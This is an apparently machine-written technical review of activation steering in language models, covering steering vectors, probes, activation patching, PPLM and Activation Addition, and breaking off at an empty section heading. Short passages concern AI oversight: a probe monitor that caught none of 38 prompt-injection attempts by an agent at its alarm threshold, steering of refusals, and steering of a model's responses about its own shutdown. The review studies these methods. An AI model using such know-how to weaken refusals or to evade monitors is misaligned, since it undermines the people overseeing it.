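# Early Activation Steering of Language Models and Its Comparison with Learned Intervention Classifiers

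## What activations are and how they can be changed

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing a language model's behavior by altering its activations as it runs, without changing its weights. The weights are values set during training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. The activations are temporary values that the model computes from its weights and the current text. Researchers have used steering to shift a model's tone or topic, to make it refuse more or fewer requests, and to try to make its answers more truthful. In the simplest methods, they add one fixed vector to the activations in the same way every time. In others, they train a classifier, a small model that sorts activations into categories, and use its output to determine part of the intervention.

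### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026). Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the token itself and from earlier tokens, never from later ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the two steps in roughly this form, with h for the activation at one layer and one token:

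h′ = h + Attention(h and the activations of earlier tokens)

next h = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives rather than overwriting it. The result is a running sum of the token's original vector and the output of every layer so far, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Steering depends on this. If a researcher adds a vector after layer 10, layer 11 and all later layers process the altered sum as if layer 10 had produced it.

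After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. Each pass produces one new token, which the model adds to the text before the next pass. To define an intervention, researchers therefore have to choose a layer, a set of token positions, and whether to repeat the change for every new token.

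### Three ways to change an activation

The most common operation is addition:

h → h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the activation towards the target behaviour and a negative one pushes it away.

Removal takes out whatever part of h lies along v:

h → h − (h·v)v

This formula assumes that v has length 1. The dot product h·v, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and summing, measures how far h extends in the direction of v. Suppose h = (3, 1) and v = (0, 1). Adding 2v gives (3, 3). Removing v gives (3, 0), and would set the second entry of any other activation to zero too. So addition shifts every activation by the same amount, while the shift from removal depends on the activation. Zhu and Zhu treat removal as an addition whose strength is −(h·v). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a direction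 to induce refusals and removes it to suppress them.

Activation replacement, which many papers call activation patching, needs two runs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt, the source, and saves its activations, then runs the model on the second prompt while overwriting one activation with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark. Repeating the swap at every layer and position shows where that information is located. What the test can find depends on the source prompt. If the source were an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the same procedure would locate the language of the prompt instead.

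The direction of copying also matters. Copying an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The results can differ. If a behaviour requires both components A and B, breaking A alone in a working run removes the behaviour, but restoring A alone in a run where both are broken does not bring it back.

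Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, applied all three operations to a single direction for positive and negative sentiment. When they added increasingly negative multiples of the direction as a model continued a glowing film review, the text became steadily more negative and stayed mostly coherent. When they removed the direction, a model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy at classifying reviews. When they replaced only the component along the direction, h → h + (h_source·v − h·v)v, the model's classification flipped on about half of their pairs of real review phrases.

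Prompting adds tokens to the context, and their activations influence those of later tokens through attention. Steering leaves the text unchanged and modifies existing activations. Fine-tuning continues the model's training, so the change persists for every later input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes steering as replacing an activation h with h + δh, and fine-tuning as replacing a weight matrix W with W + δW.

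Steering activations is closely related to editing weights and to prompting. Many steps inside a layer have the form Wh + b, where h is the input, W is a weight matrix and b is a fixed vector called the bias. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that adding a steering vector to the result is the same as changing b. Adding a vector at every token is therefore a small weight edit that someone can switch off. For a step with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, it involves 4,096 numbers, against about 16.8 million for retraining W and b in full. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) proves that vector and matrix updates can replicate a prompt's effect on a standard transformer. Zhu and Zhu prove a narrower result. Under certain conditions, changing one existing token can reproduce the effect of an added prompt token on the output of one attention head, but they do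 not extend this to a whole model.

Steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning and can be freely combined with prompts (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026). But it requires access to the model's internals, which users of ordinary chat services do not have.

### Where a steering vector comes from

How to find v is a separate decision from how to apply it, and *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) builds its experiments around this distinction. There are three common sources of v.

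The cheapest is a difference of averages. The researcher collects activations from texts that show the behaviour and from texts that do not, averages each group, and subtracts:

v = average of h with the behaviour − average of h without it

The mean-difference vector is the average of the activations for one group of texts minus the average for another. Each group can be as small as one text. For example, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*.

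A trained linear probe is another source of steering vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced probes as a tool for studying what a neural network's intermediate layers contain. A probe computes one number, w·h + b, from an activation h, and a sigmoid function turns that number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b, but not the model, so that the probabilities match human-supplied labels, such as true and false, as closely as possible. Since w has as many entries as h, researchers can also use it as a steering vector. A probe's accuracy is evidence that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

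Gradient optimisation chooses v directly by its effect on the model's output. The researcher freezes the model and adjusts only v, step by step, to make a set of desired responses more probable. In *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) write the quantity to maximise as the sum of log P(next token | prompt and earlier tokens, with h + v in place of h).

These methods sometimes produce nearly the same vector. Tigges and colleagues compared directions in the first layer of a small model using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Their probe and mean-difference directions had a similarity of 0.991, and a direction they optimised by gradient had a similarity of about 0.87 to both. Yet on real film reviews, in a different model, replacement along the optimised direction flipped 53.5% of verdicts,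 compared with 17.4% for the mean-difference direction. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) looked for a direction marking correct answers and found a similarity of only 0.10 between the probe and the mean difference. One likely reason for such gaps is that a probe can use any feature that reliably separates the two groups, even one on which they differ only slightly, whereas large differences dominate a subtraction of averages.

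Unlike the previous three methods, a sparse autoencoder does not start from a behaviour that someone has already named. It is a second network, trained without labels to reconstruct a model's activations from a much longer list of numbers, with a penalty that keeps most of the entries at zero. Its encoder computes the list from h. Its decoder has a direction for each entry, and approximates h by multiplying each direction by its entry and adding the results. Researchers hope that each direction represents one recognisable concept, and often have another language model propose a description from the texts on which the entry is large. Any of these directions can serve as v. This avoids the work of collecting labelled examples, but it is difficult to find the right entry and to know whether its description is accurate.

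### What a classifier can do in an intervention

Researchers commonly grade a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half. If two positives score 0.9 and 0.4 and two negatives score 0.6 and 0.1, the positive scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect ranking gives 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a completely reversed ranking gives 0.

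AUROC is calculated without choosing a threshold, but anyone acting on a score needs one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, monitored an AI agent for signs that it was about to obey malicious instructions planted in its data. One monitor reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao classes this result as under-supported because he had set a minimum of 40 such cases in advance. Part of the difficulty is that false alarms accumulate across the ten attempts in each case. If the attempts were independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt would become 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, per case.

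Good detection does not guarantee good steering. In Wu and colleagues' tests, probes and mean-difference vectors detected concepts about equally well, with average AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.942. When used for steering, probes scored 0.098 and mean-difference vectors 0.239 on a scale from 0 to 2.

A classifier may supply the direction in which to change an activation h. With a linear probe, researchers can use the probe's weight vector w as the steering vector v. More generally, they take the gradient of the classifier's score, which is the direction in which a small change to h raises the score fastest. This gradient always points along w for a linear probe, but it varies with h if the classifier has a curved boundary.

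Researchers may use probes to choose where to intervene. They train a probe at each of many sites in the model, see which probes separate the examples well, and intervene only at those sites. Turner and colleagues describe an early method for improving truthfulness that used this approach to select attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer.

A gate is a rule that turns the intervention on when a score passes a threshold. In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a classifier first checks whether a prompt concerns shutting the model down. If it does, the system tries up to five steering strengths and keeps the smallest that meets its conditions.

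Steering strength can also vary continuously. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) replaces the constant α with c·h + c₀, where c and c₀ are learned, and *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026) extends the idea to several attributes. The expression c·h + c₀ has the same form as a probe's score, but it sets the steering strength instead of assigning a label, so the term "classifier" fits it only loosely.

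Some classifiers predict whether an intervention will work. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) describes one that does this from the first few steps of a steered response, so researchers don't have to generate a full answer at every candidate strength.

The literature has no common name for classifiers with these jobs, so this report calls them "learned intervention classifiers". The term excludes classifiers that only raise an alarm, even if they use the same probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes for Google's Gemini models that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. A score above the threshold can trigger a safeguard, but the probe does not change the activations. An alarm can be useful where steering is not. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), probes could flag likely errors before the model answered, but steering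 failed to correct the errors in any of the seven models tested.

### What different studies can establish

Much of the early evidence for steering consists of demonstrations. Turner and colleagues gave a model the opening "I hate you because", added their love-minus-hate vector, and got a declaration of love instead of an insult. One such output shows that the effect is possible in that model, but not how often it occurs or whether a plain instruction would have worked better.

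In a benchmark comparing steering with other methods, Wu and colleagues ran many methods on the same 500 concepts and had a language model score every output by the same rules. The resulting ranking is valid for the models and scoring they used, and the top method may still perform poorly in absolute terms.

An audit measures how often steering fails by checking inputs one at a time. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarizes the best-known finding of this kind, that a vector that works on some inputs may have no effect on others or push them the wrong way. An average can hide these failures. If a vector moves 70% of inputs one point in the intended direction and 30% one point in the opposite direction, the mean effect is still +0.4.

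## First attempts, 2017 to 2022

Researchers had been changing the activations of language models for about six years when simple steering vectors became popular in 2023. Several of these early interventions used a trained classifier or an optimisation procedure, so learned methods are older than the simple vectors. Most of the evidence from this period comes from demonstrations on small models and narrow tasks.

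### The sentiment neuron

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a language model on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model was a variant of the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common design before transformers. It read text byte by byte, which in English mostly means letter by letter. After each byte, it updated its state, a list of 4,096 numbers, or units, and predicted the next byte from that state. Each state depended on the one before, so a change at one point in a text could affect everything that followed.

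The training data contained no sentiment labels. To find out what the state contained, the researchers trained a linear classifier to separate positive from negative reviews using the state at the end of each text. They applied an L1 penalty, which pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and that one of them was highly predictive on its own. A threshold on that unit correctly classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

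The researchers then held the unit at 1 or −1 while the model wrote new reviews. This amounts to replacing one component of the state h with a constant:

h → h + (c − h·v)v

Here v has a 1 at the position of the sentiment unit and 0 everywhere else, and c is the chosen value. The model praised a hammock and a pair of trousers when c was 1, and complained about a blank package and a broken product when c was −1. Some of the negative reviews also contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews. The paper prints a selection of random samples but gives no success rate.

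OpenAI wrote that the neuron contained almost all of the sentiment signal. Donnelly and Roegiest disputed this in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. They removed the neuron from the classifier's input and retrained it. On a standard set of film review sentences, its accuracy went from 91.76% to 91.87%, while a classifier that used only the sentiment neuron reached 88.52%. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen neurons each, and most of these beat the sentiment neuron alone. Much of the information about sentiment was therefore in other neurons.

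This result is compatible with the generated reviews, because Donnelly and Roegiest did not delete the unit while the model was writing. Setting one unit can change the tone of a text even if many other units carry the same information. So we can't conclude from the generated reviews that deleting the unit would leave the model unable to express sentiment.

### Correcting grammar with a classifier

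Radford and colleagues used a classifier only to identify a unit, whereas Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used classifiers to compute the intervention itself. They studied whether an LSTM chooses the singular or plural form of a verb to match the verb's subject. This is harder when another noun comes between the two, as "house" does in "The dogs near the house bark".

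The LSTM, which had two layers of 650 units, and the test both came from earlier work by Gulordava and colleagues. The LSTM gets a sentence right if it gives the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. The test has 41 original sentences and nine nonsense versions of each, made by replacing words with random ones of the same grammatical type.

First, the researchers ran the LSTM on other sentences, saved its activations after each word, and labelled them according to whether the main verb was singular or plural. They trained linear classifiers to predict this label. Classifiers on the main second-layer activations were correct about 90% of the time for sentences in which the LSTM went on to choose the right verb, but only 62% to 65% of the time when it chose the wrong one. When the researchers used a separate classifier for each word position, they found that this gap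 was already present at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared, so they decided to intervene there.

They trained four more classifiers, one for each of the two main sets of activations (the hidden activation and the memory cell) in each layer. During the test, they paused the LSTM after the subject and let the classifiers predict the number of the verb. They compared each prediction with the correct answer, calculated the gradient of the error with respect to the activations, and moved the activations a small step in the direction that reduced the error. Then the LSTM processed the rest of the sentence as usual. For a linear classifier with the usual cross-entropy error, the step is

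h → h + η(y − p)w

Here w is the classifier's weight vector, p is the probability it gives to "plural", y is 1 if the correct verb is plural and 0 if it is singular, and η is the step size, which the researchers set to 0.5. Each step is along w and is larger when the classifier's error is larger. If the correct verb is plural, the step adds 0.4w when p is 0.2 but only 0.05w when p is 0.9.

In one example, the sentence began "An official estimate issued in 2003". Without the intervention, the LSTM scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests", at −5.70 and −5.75, where higher means more likely. The intervention lowered the score of "suggest" to −6.44 and barely changed the score of "suggests", which became −5.69. The scores of the words in between hardly changed.

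On the 41 original sentences, the LSTM's accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4%, or from 32 correct answers to 35. On the 369 nonsense sentences, it rose from 70.7% to 75.6%, or from 261 correct answers to 279. The second result is stronger evidence because it comes from more sentences, although they are variations on the same 41 structures.

The intervention also used the correct label for every test sentence. This was reasonable because the experiment was meant to test whether the LSTM uses the information that the classifiers detect. It does not provide a practical way to fix errors, because someone who already knows the correct number of the verb does not need the LSTM to choose it.

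In a master's thesis, *Recoding latent sentence representations*, Ulmer (2019) tried to do without such labels. One version used the improbability of the actual next word under the model as the error signal, and others used the model's uncertainty about its own prediction. Ulmer applied the corrections during both training and testing, and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The unmodified LSTM had a perplexity of 126.6. The best version using next-word improbability reached 125.3, which was not a statistically significant improvement, and the best versions using uncertainty were worse, at about 138. These results suggest that the gradient step was of little use without a good error signal, but they are not a direct retest of the 2018 result because Ulmer measured general prediction rather than verb agreement.

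### Plug and Play Language Models

Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, used classifier gradients to control the topic and sentiment of whole passages. Their method, PPLM, worked on a version of GPT-2, a transformer from OpenAI, with 345 million weights. They left those weights alone and paired GPT-2 with a much smaller attribute model, p(a|x), which estimates how likely it is that a text x has a desired attribute a. Bayes' rule says how to combine the two:

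p(x|a) ∝ p(x) p(a|x)

The best texts are those that GPT-2 considers probable, so that p(x) is high, and that the attribute model also scores highly.

For topics, the attribute model was a list of words. Its score was the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gave to those words as the next token, so it needed no training. For sentiment, the researchers trained a single-layer classifier on film reviews. The classifier took the average of GPT-2's output activations as its input and had about 1,000 weights per attribute.

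PPLM changes what the model has stored about earlier tokens. In attention, every token has a key, which determines how much weight later tokens give it, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. Transformers usually keep these keys and values in a cache, H, so that they do not have to recompute them. Before generating each token, PPLM calculates a correction to the cache, ΔH, which starts at zero:

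ΔH → ΔH + α g/‖g‖^γ

Here g is the gradient of log p(a|x) with respect to the correction, ‖g‖ is its length, and α is the step size. The exponent γ controls the normalisation, so that every step has the same length if γ is 1, and steeper gradients produce longer steps if γ is 0. PPLM repeats the update 3 to 10 times, then runs GPT-2 with H + ΔH to get new probabilities for the next token. Unlike later gated methods, PPLM does this for every token.

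The sentiment classifier had to score a text that included the next token, but a gradient cannot pass through the random choice of a token. The classifier therefore received an average of all possible tokens, weighted by the model's probabilities.

If PPLM followed only the attribute model, it would soon produce unnatural text that happened to get a high score. Two measures protect fluency. One is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the modified and original predictions, a measure of difference that is zero when they are identical. The researchers gave it a weight of 0.01 and included it in the gradient. The other is to combine the two sets of predictions before choosing a token:

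final probability ∝ (modified probability)^s × (original probability)^(1 − s)

They found that values of s between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. Suppose the intervention raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.2. With s = 0.9, the combined value is about 0.12 before rescaling, so the original model's low probability still limits the increase.

The attribute model can also rank finished texts. The researchers generated several passages, discarded the repetitive ones, and kept the one with the highest attribute score. To separate the effects of ranking and changing the cache, they tested each alone and both together. Human annotators judged whether each passage had the intended topic or sentiment and rated its fluency from 1 to 5.

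| Method | On topic | Fluency (topic test) | Intended sentiment | Fluency (sentiment test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 3.65 |
| Changing the cache only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 2.79 |
| Both | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 3.29 |

For topics, most of the improvement came from changing the cache. For sentiment, ranking alone did about as well as changing the cache alone and produced much more fluent text. Ranking uses the classifier only as a detector and doesn't change the activations. It works when the model already produces the desired kind of text fairly often, which is more likely for a negative passage than for one about a particular topic. Combining the two methods was clearly the best way to produce the intended sentiment.

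The researchers also compared the full PPLM method with alternatives. PPLM got more passages on topic than CTRL, a 1.6-billion-weight model trained to follow control codes (56.0% to 50.0%), but did worse on sentiment (70.0% to 76.7%). In a separate comparison, PPLM did better than a method that directly raised the probabilities of suitable words, scoring 47.8% to 35.7% on topic and 61.1% to 18.9% on sentiment.

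Reversing the gradient of a classifier for toxic language gave mixed results. With prompts that other researchers had designed to provoke racist text, the share of toxic outputs fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. With three ordinary prompts that named ethnic or religious groups, the share fell for two (from 10% to 6% and from 12% to 4%) and rose for the third (from 8% to 10%).

Repeated gradient calculations made PPLM very slow. Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*, applied it to the conversation model DialoGPT and measured 148.5 seconds per token on one graphics card, or almost 50 minutes for a reply of 20 tokens. They used PPLM to generate example replies and then trained adapters on them. Adapters are small modules between the layers of a model, and those for each style or topic added less than 1.5% to the model's weights. This cut the time to 0.123 seconds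 per token, and annotators judged that the adapters' replies matched the intended style or topic more often than PPLM's. The final system did not need PPLM's classifier to calculate changes to the activations.

### One vector for each sentence

In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) tested whether a single vector could make the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million weights and 12 layers, write a particular sentence. They did not use a classifier. For each target sentence, they started with a random vector and adjusted it by gradient optimisation to make the sentence as probable as possible.

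To test a vector, they gave the model only a start token, added z to its activations, and took the most probable token at each step. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. A score of 100 means the texts match.

The test sentences came from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. With the vector added at every step after the attention part of layer 6, the model reproduced the sentences with a BLEU score of 100. Adding it only at the first step gave 99.8. The choice of layer mattered far more than the number of steps. The score was 34.0 for a vector added to the token embeddings, before the first layer, and 6.7 for one added just before the final conversion to token scores.

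This degree of control is less surprising given the size of the vectors. Each has 768 numbers, which take up 1,536 bytes at the usual precision, while Subramani and colleagues estimate that a 128-word sentence takes up about 900 bytes. A vector could in principle store the whole sentence and use the model only to decode it. To check this, the researchers optimised vectors for sentences with shuffled words and for random strings of tokens. The model reproduced the real sentences best, the shuffled ones less well and the random strings worst. This shows that the vectors depended on what GPT-2 had learned about language, but it does not rule out some memorisation.

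Next, they tried to change the sentiment of restaurant and business reviews from the website Yelp. They found a vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative sentences and averaged each group. To make a new negative sentence positive, they first found its own vector and then added a multiple of the difference:

new z = z + λ(average positive z − average negative z)

At a steering strength of λ = 1, the sentence "the desserts were very bland" did not change. At 1.5, "bland" became "tasty". When steered from positive to negative, "the taste is excellent!" became a repetitive string about a bitter taste at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. Higher strengths often caused repetition, and changing negative sentences into positive ones worked better than the reverse. A separate classifier judged whether the sentiment had changed, and BLEU measured how much of the original wording remained.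 On these measures, the method performed about as well as several autoencoder-based systems, but well below the best systems for the task.

The formula resembles a mean-difference vector, but it averages optimised vectors rather than activations, and each sentence to be changed needs its own optimisation. Activation Addition, the 2023 method that Turner and colleagues demonstrated with the prompts "Love" and "Hate", requires no optimisation. It subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's, using ordinary forward passes.

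### Replacing activations to locate information

Other researchers replaced activations to find out which parts of a model cause a behaviour. This required neither a classifier nor a steering vector.

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied gender bias in GPT-2. After "The nurse said that", one version of the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. The total effect of this change is the proportional increase in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

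To measure how much of the effect passes through a neuron, the researchers kept the word "nurse" but replaced the neuron's activation with its value from the "man" run. The resulting change in the ratio is the indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, the part that does not pass through the neuron, they used the word "man" and held the neuron at its "nurse" value. They ran both tests on 2,873 prompts, made from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. The neurons with the largest indirect effects were mostly in the token embeddings and the first layer.

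To study attention heads, the researchers used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the probabilities of continuations that fitted the nurse with those that fitted the farmer. They replaced a head's attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each earlier word, with those from the same sentence ending in "he". In the small version of GPT-2, replacing the weights of just 10 of its 144 heads had as large an effect as replacing all of them. Many of the other 134 heads reduced the effect, and the researchers had selected the 10 for their large combined effect.

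The effect of a replacement is easier to interpret when researchers predict the result beforehand. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested such predictions with replacements they called interchange interventions. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher suspects that it adds the first two and stores their sum at a certain location before adding the third. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the activation at that location with the one from a run on 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A different answer counts against the hypothesis, even if the replacement had a large effect.

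Geiger and colleagues applied this to BERT, a transformer from Google, after training it to judge whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The sentences contained words such as "every", "some" and "no", and a logical procedure gave the correct answer for each pair. Each step of the procedure determined how two matching phrases were related, and the researchers looked for a location in BERT that held the same result. They swapped activations between all pairs from a sample of 1,000 examples and measured the largest group of examples within which every swap produced the predicted answer. For nearly all steps, this group was a substantial part of the sample. The groups were much smaller for an LSTM that performed poorly on the task.

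They also trained probes to predict the relation between the objects of the two sentences. The probes found this information at nearly every location tested, but interchange interventions worked at only a few. This was early evidence that a successful probe may be a poor guide to where to intervene. *Causal Abstraction*, a theoretical paper from 2023, later extended the method to information spread across many neurons.

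Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the places where models recall facts. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes their method, causal tracing, as three runs. In the first, the model reads a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the probability of the correct answer, "Rome". In the second, the researcher adds random noise to the subject's tokens, "The Colosseum", and records the probability again. The third run uses the same noise but restores the activation at one layer and one token to its value from the first run. If this brings back much of the probability of "Rome", the activation carries information that the model needs for the answer.

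According to the summary in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), the largest effects came from MLPs in the early and middle layers. Meng and colleagues checked this result by editing the model's weights at different layers and tokens to change individual facts. The edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, which agreed with the tracing. Giulianelli and colleagues had used classifiers to choose where to intervene. Meng and colleagues used replacement for this purpose, but their final intervention changed weights instead of activations.

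### Limits of the early tasks

These models came before chat assistants, or at least had not been trained to follow instructions, so researchers could not make the now-obvious comparison between changing a model's activations and asking it for a more positive answer. With the full PPLM method, 73.7% of passages expressed the right sentiment, compared with 19.3% for unmodified GPT-2, but a model trained to follow instructions would be a much stronger baseline.

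The behaviours were also easy to recognise from individual words. A positive review contains words of praise, a passage about science contains scientific terms, and the tests of grammar and gender bias compared the probabilities of particular words or short phrases. When Madotto and colleagues read 200 replies from their adapters, they found that negative ones kept using words such as "horrible" and "terrible", and positive ones "beautiful" and "wonderful". Business was harder to control than sport, and they thought this was because its typical words, such as "car" and "store", appear in many other contexts. Making a model more truthful is a different problem because true and false statements can use the same words.

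To check for side effects, researchers measured little beyond the quality of the text, such as its fluency, variety or perplexity. They did not test whether a model with altered activations could still answer factual questions or solve problems. They also reported mostly averages. The PPLM results, for example, show how many passages had the intended topic, but not whether the intervention pushed some of the others further from it.

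None of these studies compared a classifier's gradient with a mean-difference vector for the same behaviour. Giulianelli and colleagues compared their intervention with no intervention, and Dathathri and colleagues compared theirs with ranking, changes to the output probabilities and models with additional training. The early work shows that classifiers could guide successful interventions, but not whether they were better than subtracting two averages, which takes much less computation.

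## Steering vectors made from contrasting examples

Most early interventions needed either optimisation or a trained classifier. In 2023, several groups found that subtracting the activations for one text from those for another could produce a working steering vector. Any computer that can run a model and expose its activations can therefore steer it, and trying a new idea requires only typing two new phrases. Turner and colleagues found most of their published examples within minutes.

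### Activation Addition

Turner and colleagues demonstrated Activation Addition, or ActAdd, on GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers per token. To turn "I hate you because" into something affectionate, they took these steps:

1. Run the model on "Love" and save the activations that enter a chosen layer, in this case layer 6.
2. Do the same for "Hate", padding the shorter prompt if the two have different numbers of tokens.
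3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first, position by position.
4. Multiply the result by the steering strength, in this case 5.
5. Run the model on "I hate you because" as far as layer 6, add the result at the first positions, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

At each of those positions, the change is

h → h + α(h_Love − h_Hate)

If activations were single numbers, with 7 for "Love", 4 for "Hate" and 20 for the matching position of the new prompt, the new value would be 20 + 5 × (7 − 4) = 35. The method does not change the activation of the last word, "because", at layer 6, but the change at the earlier position affects it in later layers through attention.

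Subtraction removes whatever the two prompts have in common, which turned out to be important. When the researchers added the activations for "Love" without subtracting anything meaningful, the model kept insulting the reader.

Turner and colleagues tested whether a steering vector only adds the equivalent of an extra word to the prompt. They subtracted the layer 20 activations for "Calm" from those for "Anger" and added the difference at layer 20, which made the model's output abusive. When they instead took the difference from the model's input, before any layer had processed the words, and added it at layer 20, the text was hardly angrier than usual, so most of the effect depended on what the first 20 layers had computed.

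A second test used a vector for "weddings". It reduced the model's perplexity on sentences about weddings to 0.875 times its normal value and barely changed perplexity on other sentences (0.994 times). Putting the word "weddings" in front of every sentence lowered perplexity on the wedding sentences by a similar amount (to 0.890 times) but raised it on the others (to 1.132 times), so the vector and the word work differently. The test is less informative about prompting in general, since someone who wanted stories about weddings would ask for them in a full sentence.

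### What Activation Addition could and could not do

With the wedding vector added at the best layer, over 90% of continuations of a neutral prompt contained wedding-related words, compared with about 2% without steering. Turner and colleagues then made vectors from single words for a range of topics and generated 100 continuations with each. GPT-3.5 rated the steered text as being on the intended topic 5% to 20% more often than unsteered text for every topic except art.

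For sentiment, the researchers gave the beginnings of film reviews to two larger models, OPT (6.7 billion parameters) and LLaMA-3 (8 billion), and tried to steer the continuations toward the opposite opinion. For toxicity, they used prompts that often lead to offensive text. Disfluency in the table is the output's perplexity under another model, so lower is better.

| Test | Model | Unsteered | Steered | Disfluency, unsteered | Disfluency, steered |
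|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative review turned positive | OPT | 44.5% | 56.4% | 9.38 | 20.95 |
| Negative review turned positive | LLaMA-3 | 41.7% | 66.9% | 6.09 | 15.2 |
| Positive review turned negative | OPT | 17.5% | 43.2% | 8.95 | 24.2 |
| Positive review turned negative | LLaMA-3 | 13.8% | 26.8% | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Toxicity score | OPT | 0.134 | 0.112 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Toxicity score | LLaMA-3 | 0.114 | 0.108 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

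The vector clearly changed sentiment but made the text considerably less fluent. Its effect on toxicity was small, particularly in LLaMA-3. Two methods that adjust output probabilities were better than ActAdd at turning positive reviews negative, with success rates of 53.2% and 63.1%, although the second produced far less fluent text. The figures for the other methods came largely from earlier papers, which sampled text differently and used another model to measure fluency, so the comparisons with unsteered models are more reliable.

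To look for side effects, Turner and colleagues asked GPT-2-XL to complete 29,774 factual sentences, with and without a wedding vector, and checked whether the right word was among its top predictions. The vector made almost no difference. The result is reassuring, but the test covered only one vector in one fairly weak model and did not include reasoning.

Some of the failures came from the strength, layer or position at which a vector was added. A vector made from "I talk about weddings constantly" and its negation produced broken sentences at a strength of 100. Adding a wedding vector in roughly the first nine layers made ordinary text about shipping less probable, but adding it in layers 10 to 17 did not. Vectors added at the end of a prompt, rather than the beginning, tended to break the grammar of the continuation.

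Other failures suggest limits on what such vectors can express. The researchers tried to add a conditional rule that would make the model follow the word "goose" with a scream, but a prompt about geese in New York's parks then produced gibberish. They also spent about an hour trying to find a vector that made GPT-2-XL speak French, without success, though the model's French was poor to begin with.

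The published examples make the method look somewhat better than it was. Turner and colleagues generated three continuations for each example and printed the one they found most compelling. They also dropped one of their 12 chosen vectors because its results were unimpressive. For a vector made from "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France", they printed a continuation in which people flock to the Vatican to see the tower. In the other two, people go to Florence and to the French Quarter of New Orleans.

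### Contrastive Activation Addition

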